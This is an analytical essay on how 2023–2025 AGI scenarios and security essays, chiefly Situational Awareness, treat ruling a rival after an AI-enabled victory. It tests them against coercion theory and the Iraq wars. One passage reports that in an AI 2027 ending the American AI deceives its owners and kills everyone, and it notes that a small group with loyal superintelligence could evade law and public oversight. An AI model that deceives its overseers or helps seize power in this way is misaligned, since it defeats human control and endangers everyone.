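# What AGI scenarios and national-security essays of 2023–2025 say about rule after victory

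## What would a plan for ruling after victory have to contain?

Between 2023 and 2025, a number of AI researchers, company heads and defence analysts argued that the first country to build very advanced AI could become too strong for any other to resist. Most had the United States and China in mind. They wrote at length about how a country might reach that position and the danger if a rival got there first. The separate question of what happens once the rival has lost or conceded, and the winner wants something from it, belongs as much to the study of coercion, peace settlements and military occupation as to the study of AI. Writers on war worked out most of the concepts for it decades ago.

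### The texts

Five texts from 2023 to 2025 are the most relevant here, and all treat a decisive advantage from AI as a serious possibility. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays recommending that the United States win the AI race and then use its lead to set rules for everyone else. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but it also recommends that a coalition of democracies "use AI to achieve robust military superiority," as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

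AI 2027, from April 2025, is a forecast written as a story with dated events and two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they are predicting, not recommending. The other two main texts, both from 2025, are closer to defence planning. *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from the research institute RAND, analyses the problems planners would face. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out how states might deter one another from gaining a monopoly in the first place. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) draws on Aschenbrenner, RAND and Hendrycks to describe the doctrine that powerful AI leads to a decisive advantage.

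Readers can fairly expect different things from different kinds of text. Someone who recommends winning should explain what the victory is for and how to keep it, because the sacrifices and risks of the race only make sense in light of that. Forecasters whose story continues past the victory need a mechanism for each step, whether or not they like the outcome. Strategists who want to prevent anyone from winning can reasonably spend less time on what a winner would do. If any of these works leaves out rule after victory, the omission does not show that such rule would fail.

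The scenarios and essays share some terms. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research, would take a country from AGI to superintelligence. AI 2027 measures the speed-up with a multiplier, which is 1.5 if researchers with AI make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would have made in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 4, for an AI that codes better than any human, to 2,000 for superintelligence. At that pace, a small lead (how far ahead in time one country's AI is of its nearest rival's) becomes a large gap in ability, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

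The military result would be overmatch, superiority so great that the opponent cannot resist effectively in battle. Aschenbrenner illustrates such superiority with the coalition's defeat of Iraq in 1991, and uses the word "overmatch" in a footnote on arms control. He argues there that the superpowers could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain overmatch by cheating. If each side had very few weapons, or technology were changing fast, one secret crash programme could give a side overmatch.

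### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term that links this literature, decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A country that could destroy any army on earth, but could not get its orders obeyed in the countries it had beaten, would therefore not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. A writer who argues from an intelligence explosion to overmatch, and then calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, is also claiming, without an argument, that the victor could make the defeated countries obey.

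Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from using it. In Grace's account of the chapter, he then asks whether the holder would form a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. That question is about what the holder would choose to do, since the advantage is by definition enough to let it dominate.

Several later writers use narrower ideas. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom and then substitutes a more specific meaning, having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. This describes a contest and no longer includes domination. *The Manhattan Trap* uses "decisive military advantage", for which superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner also writes of a decisive military advantage,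 but a few lines later he calls it "complete dominance".

The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them, and may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from May 2025, still lists as open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, which methods of establishing strategic control would work, and whether cyber attacks would be enough.

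### Force, threats and promises

The best tool for finding where overmatch stops being useful comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of modern nuclear strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. A strong enough country can expel, seize, disarm, confine or exterminate regardless of what the other side wants, but "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." Coercion uses the threat of pain to give the victim a reason to act, and it works best when the pain is held in reserve. A fighter can knock a man out by force alone, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the fighter needs a hold that hurts until the man walks.

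Schelling concluded that even total victory provides at best "an opportunity for unopposed violence against the enemy population", and this applies directly to a winner with superior AI. One of his examples is a Persian commander, described by Xenophon, who had driven off the enemy's soldiers and occupied their land. The commander wanted the inhabitants to come down from the hills, settle in their houses and submit, so he burned villages and sent prisoners up with a warning that he would burn the rest. Winning the battle had only put him in a position to bargain. Overmatch would easily provide the opportunity for such violence, but what the winner could gain from it is a separate question.

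Coercion includes deterrence, which uses a threat to keep someone from starting something, and compellence, which uses threats or limited harm to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. In "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained why compellence is usually harder. A country that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, but one that wants to compel has to move first and often has to keep up the pressure until the other side acts, so the pressure must be tolerable to the country applying it. Compellence also needs a deadline, and its demands can easily be unclear. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and "cooperate" has no natural end. One form can also follow the other. Forcing a rival to close its AI programme is compellence, while keeping the programme closed is nearer to deterrence, provided the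 winner can detect a violation.

Soldiers do not always distinguish compellence from brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that a draft of the US military's Joint Publication 1.0 used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. An officer who learned the word from that draft would have no term for compliance obtained by threat, which is most of what a winner wants from a defeated country.

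A threat also needs assurance, a believable promise that an opponent who complies will not suffer the harm anyway. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he thinks that standing still will save him. Under deterrence, an opponent who holds back sees the promise kept each day, but under compellence the loser has to give something up first and trust the winner not to demand more. Schelling thought that little except a long record of kept promises could demonstrate in advance that the winner would stop there. Overmatch makes the threat easier to believe but the assurance harder to believe, because the loser can see that nothing would prevent a further demand.

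James Fearon, a political scientist, showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such promises can fail even between leaders who understand each other perfectly. A commitment problem, as he uses the term, arises when two sides cannot reach a deal that both would prefer to war because at least one would later have reason to break it. For example, two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but if each would most like to shoot the other in the back and there is no sheriff, neither can rely on the other's word.

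Fearon's model of a rising power resembles an AI race. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B divide something worth 1 every year, forever. Each values next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's, so the total is worth 10. A war costs each side 1. A would win a war this year with probability 0.5, but new weapons raise that to 0.9 from next year. If B fights now, it expects half the total minus the cost of war, or 4. A binding promise to split everything equally would give each side 5, which is better than war for both. But next year A can demand everything, and B will give way because fighting then would be worth nothing to it. So the most A can credibly offer is the whole of this year's share, worth 1. B expects more from fighting now, so it attacks. In general, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost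 of war and δ is the weight on next year. Here the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01.

In Fearon's model, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to invade. He sees the same fear in 1939, when Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence and finds that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any country has it. The problem would continue after the race, since a country deciding whether to surrender its warheads or data centres would be in Finland's position. The model does not show how the winner would rule, because Fearon assumes, for simplicity, that whoever wins a war imposes its preferred outcome in every later period.

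### Four things a winner might want

At a minimum, a winner might want to disarm its rival. Schelling lists disarmament among the things that force can do alone, and it is the aim for which overmatch matters most. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, an operation that needs nobody's consent. If the loser rebuilds, the winner can strike again, as long as it keeps its lead and can find the targets.

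Stopping one activity, such as a rival AI programme, takes more, because bombs can wreck a data centre but the engineers and their knowledge remain, and computers have many lawful uses. The loser's government would have to police its own companies and laboratories, report what they do and admit inspectors. A nonproliferation regime, a system of rules, inspections and penalties meant to stop the spread of a dangerous technology, depends on compliance, which means continuing to obey even when the winner is not looking. Aschenbrenner doubts that an arms-control treaty could survive an intelligence explosion, because the reward for secretly breaking it would be so large. A defeated country under a ban would have the same incentive to cheat, though a winner far enough ahead might be able to ignore a rival that started late.

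Imposed regime change, the replacement of a country's government by a foreign power, needs the cooperation of many more people. Removing a president by force does not by itself make the ministries, police and army obey the successor, or keep the successor following the winner's policy once there is a local public to satisfy. Powell (2006) argued that disputes that seem to allow no compromise are really commitment problems. Fearon's possible example of such a dispute is the question of which prince should rule Spain. On Powell's view, the old rulers might step down in return for safety and some share of power if they could trust the offer.

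Administering the rival's territory requires the most. An occupation, the temporary rule of a territory by a foreign army, depends less on any single local politician, because the occupier can dismiss a disloyal minister. It depends more on the rest of the population, because clerks have to keep the registers, engineers have to run the power stations, witnesses have to talk to the police and residents have to pay their taxes, all under foreign orders. Even lopsided conquests have needed local help. When a reader of Grace's summary offered the Spanish defeat of the Aztecs and Incas by a few hundred men as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, others replied that hostages, epidemic disease and large numbers of local rebels had also helped the Spaniards.

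This ordering concerns continuing cooperation, not cost or cruelty. A winner would need no cooperation from a population it was willing to expel or kill entirely, and would need much less if its machines could replace the clerks and the police.

### Six questions

A plan for any of these aims has to answer six questions, although for disarmament alone some of the answers may be short.

1. What does the winner demand? "Destroy these missiles" has an end point that both sides can recognise. "Never threaten us again" does not, and a government cannot comply with a demand whose limits it cannot see.

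2. How does the winner detect breaches? Fearon's other main cause of war is private information that leaders have reason to misrepresent. Defeat does not remove it: a beaten government still knows what it has hidden, and may still gain by hiding it.

3. How does the winner punish breaches, and at what cost to itself? The power to destroy a country is a poor answer to a late report or a locked laboratory. Schelling observed that a threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is not believable until the bomb is in the air, when the damage is done. Small breaches call for penalties that the winner can afford to repeat for years.

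4. What does the loser get, and why should it believe the promise? A generous offer is only part of an answer. The other part is whatever would make it expensive for the winner to go back on its word.

5. Who administers the territory? The winner might use its own officials, local collaborators, a new national government or machines. It has to find them, protect them and check what they do.

6. What keeps the arrangement going, including control of the winner's own AI? Leads can shrink, and elections can replace the leaders who made the promises. The AI itself may not be obedient: in one ending of AI 2027 the American system deceives its owners and then kills everyone. Even an obedient one raises the matter of whom it obeys. AI 2027 includes a warning that a small group with fully loyal superintelligence could keep power without regard to the law, the public or its former allies. A promise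 made to the loser by the winning country's government would then be worth only as much as that group's word.

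## What did the 1991 Gulf War settle, and what was left to enforce?

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. An American-led coalition of 42 countries began bombing Iraq and its army in Kuwait on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped on 28 February, with Kuwait free. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses this war in *Situational Awareness* to show how decisive a lead in military technology can be. In his account, the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of the world's fourth-largest army, which roughly matched it in troops, tanks and artillery and had ample time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

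Aschenbrenner converts decades of lead into years based on how fast he expects military technology to advance. If superintelligence compresses a century of progress into less than a decade, each year of lead is worth more than ten ordinary years, so two or three years would match or exceed the gap he sees in 1991. This calculation covers only the invention of weapons, and an army must also build them in quantity and learn to use them. Aschenbrenner allows for such delays, though he expects automated factories to shorten them.

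### How well the figures hold up

The coalition lost even fewer soldiers in battle than his figure of 292 suggests. That figure appears to include only Americans, about half of whom died outside combat. *Desert storm numbers* (2015), published by the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, lists 148 American battle deaths and 145 others. In *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), the political scientist John Mueller counts 146 Americans and 63 other coalition soldiers killed in battle, and says Iraqi defenders directly killed at most 54 of those Americans. The other Americans died from friendly fire, unexploded munitions and a missile that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

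Iraqi deaths are much less certain. A week after the ceasefire, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney put them in the tens of thousands but doubted that anyone would ever know the number (Los Angeles Times, *Number of Iraqis Killed in War May Never Be Known*, 1991). Mueller thinks that probably only a few thousand soldiers died. He notes that only five of the nearly 64,000 prisoners in American custody died of combat wounds, and that American forces buried just 577 Iraqis. Carl Conetta's *The Wages of War* (2003) estimates 20,000 to 26,000 deaths. Captured officers reported that air attacks had killed an average of 2.5 per cent of their units, which gives 9,000 dead among the roughly 360,000 men in the theatre. Conetta adds 8,000 to 10,500 deaths in ground operations and 3,000 to 6,000 at airfields, depots and other fixed sites, though the estimate for fixed sites is little more than an assumption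 about deaths per target. His total looks safer than Mueller's, because an Army reconstruction he cites found 590 Iraqis killed in a single battle, more than all the American burials in Mueller's count, but it supports only the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range.

The tank figure is plausible for the whole war but not for the 100-hour ground war alone. Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) reports that the six-week air campaign destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre and left about 2,000, so about 1,800 had been destroyed before the ground attack began.

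Aschenbrenner's account of the two armies' sizes needs the most correction. By Mueller's reading of the standard reference on armed forces, Iraq's army ranked sixth at best, and only if one counts reservists, who often never reported for duty. The US Air Force's survey found no more than 336,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre when the bombing started. A congressional report put the number at 183,000 when the ground war began, while the coalition had up to 795,000. A March 1991 table in GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War documents, also gives the coalition more artillery, more armoured troop carriers and three times as many aircraft. The coalition had superior numbers overall, so it did not need technology to make up for a smaller force.

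### Why the coalition won

Troop numbers do not explain the result, because in several of the main battles the Americans had about as many troops as the Iraqis, or fewer. On 26 February, three American cavalry troops (company-sized units) attacked a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

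Biddle argues that technology alone cannot explain such results either. The US Marines fought mostly in tanks of 1960s design, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the best American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a well-drilled opponent whose tanks simulated Soviet models. Superior skill alone cannot explain the results either, since the Israelis in 1967 had a comparable advantage and lost soldiers at more than ten times the coalition's rate.

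He argues that the two multiplied each other, because new technology made mistakes more damaging and the Iraqis made many. The Republican Guard heaped loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The heaps marked the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away, and American crews saw their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it and come out the other side. Iraqi outposts failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi tank crews had learned to run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many were out of their vehicles when the ground attack arrived.

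Biddle tested the idea with computer simulations of 73 Easting. He started from a detailed reconstruction of the battle and changed a few conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle: Iraqis poorly dug in and without warning | 2 |
| Iraqis well dug in and warned | almost 50 |
| Iraqis well dug in but without warning | 5 |
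| Iraqis warned but poorly dug in | about 2 |
| Both Iraqi errors, Americans without thermal sights | 16 |
| Iraqis warned but poorly dug in, Americans without thermal sights | 39 |
| Both Iraqi errors, Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both Iraqi errors, full American technology, American formation strung out | more than 25 |

In the simulations, the American force with its full technology wins with few losses if the defender makes even one of the two mistakes. If the defender makes neither, the American force loses more than 70 per cent of its strength despite having the same technology. The simulations cover one battle and two of the many Iraqi errors, and Biddle warns that they are no substitute for observing real events.

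Mueller gives most of the credit to the Iraqis' unwillingness to fight. Many soldiers had gone home on leave before the war and never come back, and most of those at the front surrendered when they could. His explanation is persuasive for the conscripts on the border but less so for the Republican Guard, which fired on American vehicles at close range and counterattacked after dark. Biddle counts at least 600 Iraqi tanks that fought back.

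Daryl Press's 2001 article *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War and the Future of Warfare* argued that six weeks of bombing had not seriously damaged the Iraqi army's ability to move, communicate, supply itself or fight. A 2007 blog post, Defense Statecraft's *Airpower in the Gulf War*, replies that losing some 40 per cent of a force's armour is hardly minor, and that the front-line troops, who had been bombed most heavily, collapsed first. Biddle's figures support both sides. The Republican Guard lost under 24 per cent of its tanks to air attack and still fought, as Press would expect, but fear of aircraft had driven crews out of many of the tanks that the Americans then destroyed.

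The war's lesson for a lead in AI depends on which explanation is right. If Press is right, the war is weak evidence that remote attack can defeat an army without ground forces. If Mueller is right, it shows what happens to conscripts holding someone else's country for a ruler many of them hated, and it is a poor guide to how a great power would defend its own territory. If Biddle is right, the value of a lead depends on the opponent's competence, and a rival whose AI was a year or two behind might still use it to plan a defence with far fewer errors than Iraq's. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) reports that the Chinese military studied the war closely but mostly concluded that its services needed to operate jointly, and paid less attention to the gap in skill between the two sides.

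The Gulf War is evidence for a narrower claim than the one Aschenbrenner uses it to illustrate. It suggests that well-trained troops with a broad technological lead and greater numbers can destroy an army that makes serious mistakes. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still be right, since superintelligence could widen the gap in skill as well as in equipment, and Biddle says that future weapons might change the dynamics he describes.

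### The ceasefire and the uprisings

Aschenbrenner calls the war "a helpful illustration" of a decisive lead. He uses it to show advantage on the battlefield, not as a model for peace, and his proposal for a bargain with the losers comes elsewhere in the essay. Iraq after the ceasefire is relevant here because the same winner, with the same superiority, spent the next twelve years trying to make a defeated government comply with its demands.

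The coalition's aim was to free Kuwait. In November 1990 the UN Security Council had authorised "all necessary means" to get the Iraqi army out, but not the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. The coalition drove the army out completely, which is close to what Thomas Schelling meant by brute force. Mueller argues that the planners neglected what should follow until the war was ending, and RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) calls the handling of the war's end haphazard. Washington expected Hussein to fall without further American effort. On 15 February President George H. W. Bush had publicly urged the Iraqi army and people to remove him.

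In March, Shia Arabs in the south and Kurds in the north rebelled. At the ceasefire talks, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had let the Iraqis keep flying helicopters, which they said they needed because the bombing had destroyed their bridges. Hussein's forces used the helicopters against the rebels. American troops were still in southern Iraq and could have intervened, but the Bush administration feared the country's break-up and a long entanglement. Mueller cites two estimates of 35,000 dead, several times his figure for Iraqi soldiers killed in the war itself. About two million people fled their homes. The regime had just lost one of the most lopsided battles in modern history, but it could still defeat its own population because enough soldiers, policemen and party officials continued to obey it.

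On 3 April 1991, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, and Iraq accepted it three days later. It required Iraq to respect its border with Kuwait, pay compensation, and give up all chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any attempt to build nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declaration and supervise the destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part. The Council kept in force the trade embargo it had imposed in August 1990, with exceptions for food and medicine.

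### Disarmament that nobody could confirm

The inspections show how a defeated country can largely obey a demand while the winner remains convinced that it has not. Iraq began by cheating. Its first declaration covered only part of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents on the nuclear weapons programme and refused to give them back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

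In the summer of 1991 Hussein's government also secretly destroyed much of what it had failed to declare. It kept no proper records, apparently hoping to get rid of the evidence along with the weapons. When it admitted this in 1992, inspectors had to work from fragments in the desert and the accounts of officials who had already lied to them. They could not verify Iraq's count of the missiles it had destroyed as they could for those they had blown up themselves.

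Under UNSCOM's supervision, Iraq nevertheless destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, much of which had survived the bombing. Cameras, sampling and surprise visits made it hard for Iraq to restart production. But in July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, though it still denied having put them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Baghdad, afraid of what he might reveal, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also handed over a huge cache of documents from a chicken farm, which showed that the weapons programmes had been larger than it had said.

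From then on, each disclosure closed a gap in the record but also proved that the previous "full" declaration had been false, which made the next one harder to believe. Inspectors could now find much the same evidence, such as incomplete paperwork, nervous officials and closed doors, whether Iraq was hiding its last few warheads or had nothing left to hide. Iraq also had reasons for secrecy that had little to do with stockpiles. Hussein wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to remain unsure what weapons he had, and he feared that inspectors were mapping the security services that protected him. That fear had some basis, since press reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on those services.

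The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002, under a new organisation and with war again threatened. In under four months they carried out more than 700 inspections. They found no stockpiles but began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and Britain still invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found no stockpile of biological weapons, but believed that Hussein had hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

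The threat of force, inspections and sanctions had therefore achieved most of the aims of Resolution 687. The winners did not know this, and they went to war to disarm Iraq more than a decade after it had got rid of most of the weapons. Better sensors help more with finding a hidden factory than with establishing that none exists. Establishing that nobody is violating a ban on advanced AI would be even harder, because a copy of a trained model can fit on a few storage drives.

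### Six questions put to containment

The resolution's demands on weapons were unusually precise, but American leaders also wanted Hussein removed from power, a demand that no inspector could certify as met. In May 1991 Bush said that he did not want sanctions lifted while Hussein remained in power. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that compliance on weapons should be enough to end sanctions. On 31 October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support Hussein's removal. Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM the same day.

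By making Hussein's removal a condition of relief, Washington also undermined what the settlement offered Iraq. Resolution 687 promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports, above all oil, once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, but the United States could veto that agreement. Hussein could reasonably conclude that full disclosure would expose his security services and his weakness against Iran without ending the ban. He may well have cheated under a more believable offer too, as he did in the first weeks of the inspections, but Washington gave up the best way to find out.

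The winners were far better at detecting breaches than at punishing them. The United States fired cruise missiles at Iraqi targets in 1993 and 1996, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed about 100 targets over four days to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. The raids damaged military and security sites, but they also ended inspections for four years, and the winners lost their main means of finding further breaches. Sanctions were cheaper than bombing and could go on for years, but they hurt ordinary Iraqis rather than the government. A study Mueller cites attributes 111,000 Iraqi deaths, 70,000 of them among children under 15, to the damage to health that followed the war. Bombing, the uprisings, sanctions and Hussein's obstruction all contributed to that damage. From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and Hussein's government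 used its control of rations and contracts to strengthen its hold on power.

Hussein's ministries kept administering most of Iraq, but not the Kurdish north. In April 1991 the United States, Britain and France sent troops and aircraft there to protect refugees, and barred Iraqi planes from flying north of the 36th parallel. Hussein withdrew his officials from much of the area later that year, and Kurdish parties held elections in 1992 and set up their own government. This was the most durable political change the winners made before 2003, and it depended on local people who were already organised and wanted the protection. In the south the allies imposed a second no-fly zone in August 1992, but Hussein's army and police kept control on the ground.

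The arrangement lasted as long as it did because the United States was willing to pay for it. American and British pilots patrolled the zones for more than a decade, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars a year, without losing a piloted aircraft to Iraqi fire. The bases also needed protection, and in 1996 a lorry bomb killed 19 American airmen in Saudi Arabia. France left the northern patrols at the end of 1996 and the southern ones in 1998, and it joined Russia and China in pressing for looser sanctions. The zones helped keep Iraq from attacking Kuwait again, and in 1994 Iraq formally recognised Kuwait's independence and border. Military superiority did not enable the winners to keep their partners committed, or to settle what they themselves would accept as success. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration was no longer prepared to live with doubt about Iraqi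 weapons.

### From invasion to occupation

About 175,000 American, British and other troops, less than a quarter of the force assembled in 1991, invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. They took Baghdad in three weeks. About 140 Americans had died by 1 May, when Bush announced the end of major combat operations. The invasion was in some ways a more impressive demonstration of overmatch than the first war, since a much smaller force had destroyed a whole government, not just driven an army out of Kuwait.

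The United States now had to decide who would administer Iraq, a question it had avoided in 1991. It set up the Coalition Provisional Authority under Paul Bremer, an American diplomat. In May 2003 Bremer's first order barred senior members of Hussein's Baath Party from public employment, and his second dissolved the army. The orders removed people the occupiers distrusted, but also many who knew how to run ministries, schools and garrisons, and they put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Looters had already stripped government buildings. An insurgency grew through the summer, and after 2006 much of the violence was between Sunni and Shia Iraqis. The occupiers could not fully protect civilians or easily tell them apart from fighters.

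The formal occupation ended on 28 June 2004, when Bremer handed over to an interim Iraqi government, but American troops stayed until December 2011. Their number peaked at about 170,000 in 2007. Nearly 4,500 Americans and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died, with roughly 97 per cent of the American deaths coming after Bush's announcement. Congress provided about $800 billion, whereas the 1991 war had cost about $61 billion, most of it paid by other countries. The later Iraqi governments owed their existence to the invasion, but they kept close ties with Iran and in 2011 refused to grant American soldiers the legal immunity that the United States required for keeping a force in the country. American forces returned at the Iraqi government's request in 2014, after Iraqi army units trained and equipped by the United States abandoned Mosul to the Islamic State.

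## What does Situational Awareness propose once the United States has won?

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States let the Communist Party go on governing China, promise to stay out of its affairs and share the wealth from superintelligence, provided China gives up building superintelligence of its own. He does not propose an occupation. His plan avoids the mistake Washington made with Iraq, when it weakened its settlement by insisting that Saddam Hussein had to go. The plan takes up two short passages of a 165-page essay, and he added some detail on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, the month the essay came out.

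### The offer

Aschenbrenner's plan in *Situational Awareness* depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is only two months, he expects that the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China, with no time to make its own AI safe, while new weapons kept upsetting deterrence. Even a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to work on safety and still finish first.

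Situational Awareness proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they join a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms. In a race with a two-year lead, Washington would make this offer once both governments could see that the United States was going to win. China would accept because it could no longer win, and Washington's aim would be to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage its project.

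The offer therefore comes when victory is in sight but not complete. The United States might have superintelligence running in its data centres but not yet the drones and missile defences to protect them. Aschenbrenner thinks a rival would have a strong incentive to attack during that interval. His offer is partly meant to give the rival a reason not to, which makes it quite different from the terms the Security Council dictated to Iraq in 1991.

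*Situational Awareness* describes two circles of countries in its chapter *IV. The Project*, which is mostly about the government programme that would build superintelligence. In the inner circle, democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO members would pool their scientists, chips and factories. The model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt combined their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else unless both agreed.

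The outer circle would be open to dictatorships. Its models are Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members would receive the benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, commit to deploying AI safely and accept limits on civilian applications that could also have military uses.

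On the podcast, Aschenbrenner made the offer to China sound more generous. China would get its "slice of the galaxy". Democracies would lead the new order but let China do what it wanted. China could also keep some computing power, up to an agreed ratio "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever".

### Policing without interfering

A ban on superintelligence projects and a limit on computing power are different demands, and Aschenbrenner never gives a ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Another part of the interview suggests that China's share would have to be well below a quarter. He worried there that if American companies put a quarter of their AI computing capacity in Middle Eastern dictatorships, those governments might seize it and steal the AI as well. They could then run the equivalent of 33 million extremely able scientists, perhaps enough to develop terrible biological weapons.

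Large data centres are easy to find, but it is harder to know what they are doing. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out that satellites can see them, their power consumption reveals them and a cruise missile could destroy one, whereas countries can hide nuclear weapons in submarines and mountains. Aschenbrenner said that it is difficult to tell computers training a new model from computers running a finished one, so an inspector would need to know what the machines were calculating as well as how many there were.

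The ban would also have to cover smaller data centres each year. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about 3.2 times less computing each year. Suppose a forbidden project needs a 10-gigawatt data centre when the deal is signed, which is his figure for the first AGI, and Chinese researchers keep up the same pace. Four years later, the project would need a hundredth as much power, or 100 megawatts. Cutting China off from American discoveries would slow this down, but Chinese researchers could make their own.

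The blogger Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails here. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can control, while anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it without limit. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American reasoning models in January 2025 using published research and reverse engineering. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since few factories can make them. But Aschenbrenner thinks China may well be able to make good enough chips in large numbers, so the United States might have to police the chip factories too. The tools for checking an agreement are still at the planning stage. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND published a strategy in 2026 calling for the United States to build, among other things, technology for verifying agreements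 and visibility into computing power.

This would be hard to reconcile with a promise of noninterference. China's data centres would also serve its banks, army and police, so an American AI that could check every calculation in them would expose far more than Iraq feared when it suspected weapons inspectors of mapping its security services. Aschenbrenner could reply that noninterference covers everything except dangerous AI, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants in dozens of countries without trying to run those countries. That works if AI remains a separate industry, but he expects AI to take over much of the economy and the armed forces, and the exception would then cover most of what a government does. Equipment that revealed only whether a banned project was under way would help a great deal, if somebody could build it and both sides trusted it.

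Some of his other proposals make the promise harder to keep. In *Situational Awareness* he wants the United States to "subvert" any attempt by Russia, North Korea or Iran to use their own superintelligence to develop weapons, and to be ready to shut down rogue systems that escape from careless projects abroad. On the podcast he said Americans should be working on a Stuxnet for the Chinese project. Stuxnet was the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel.

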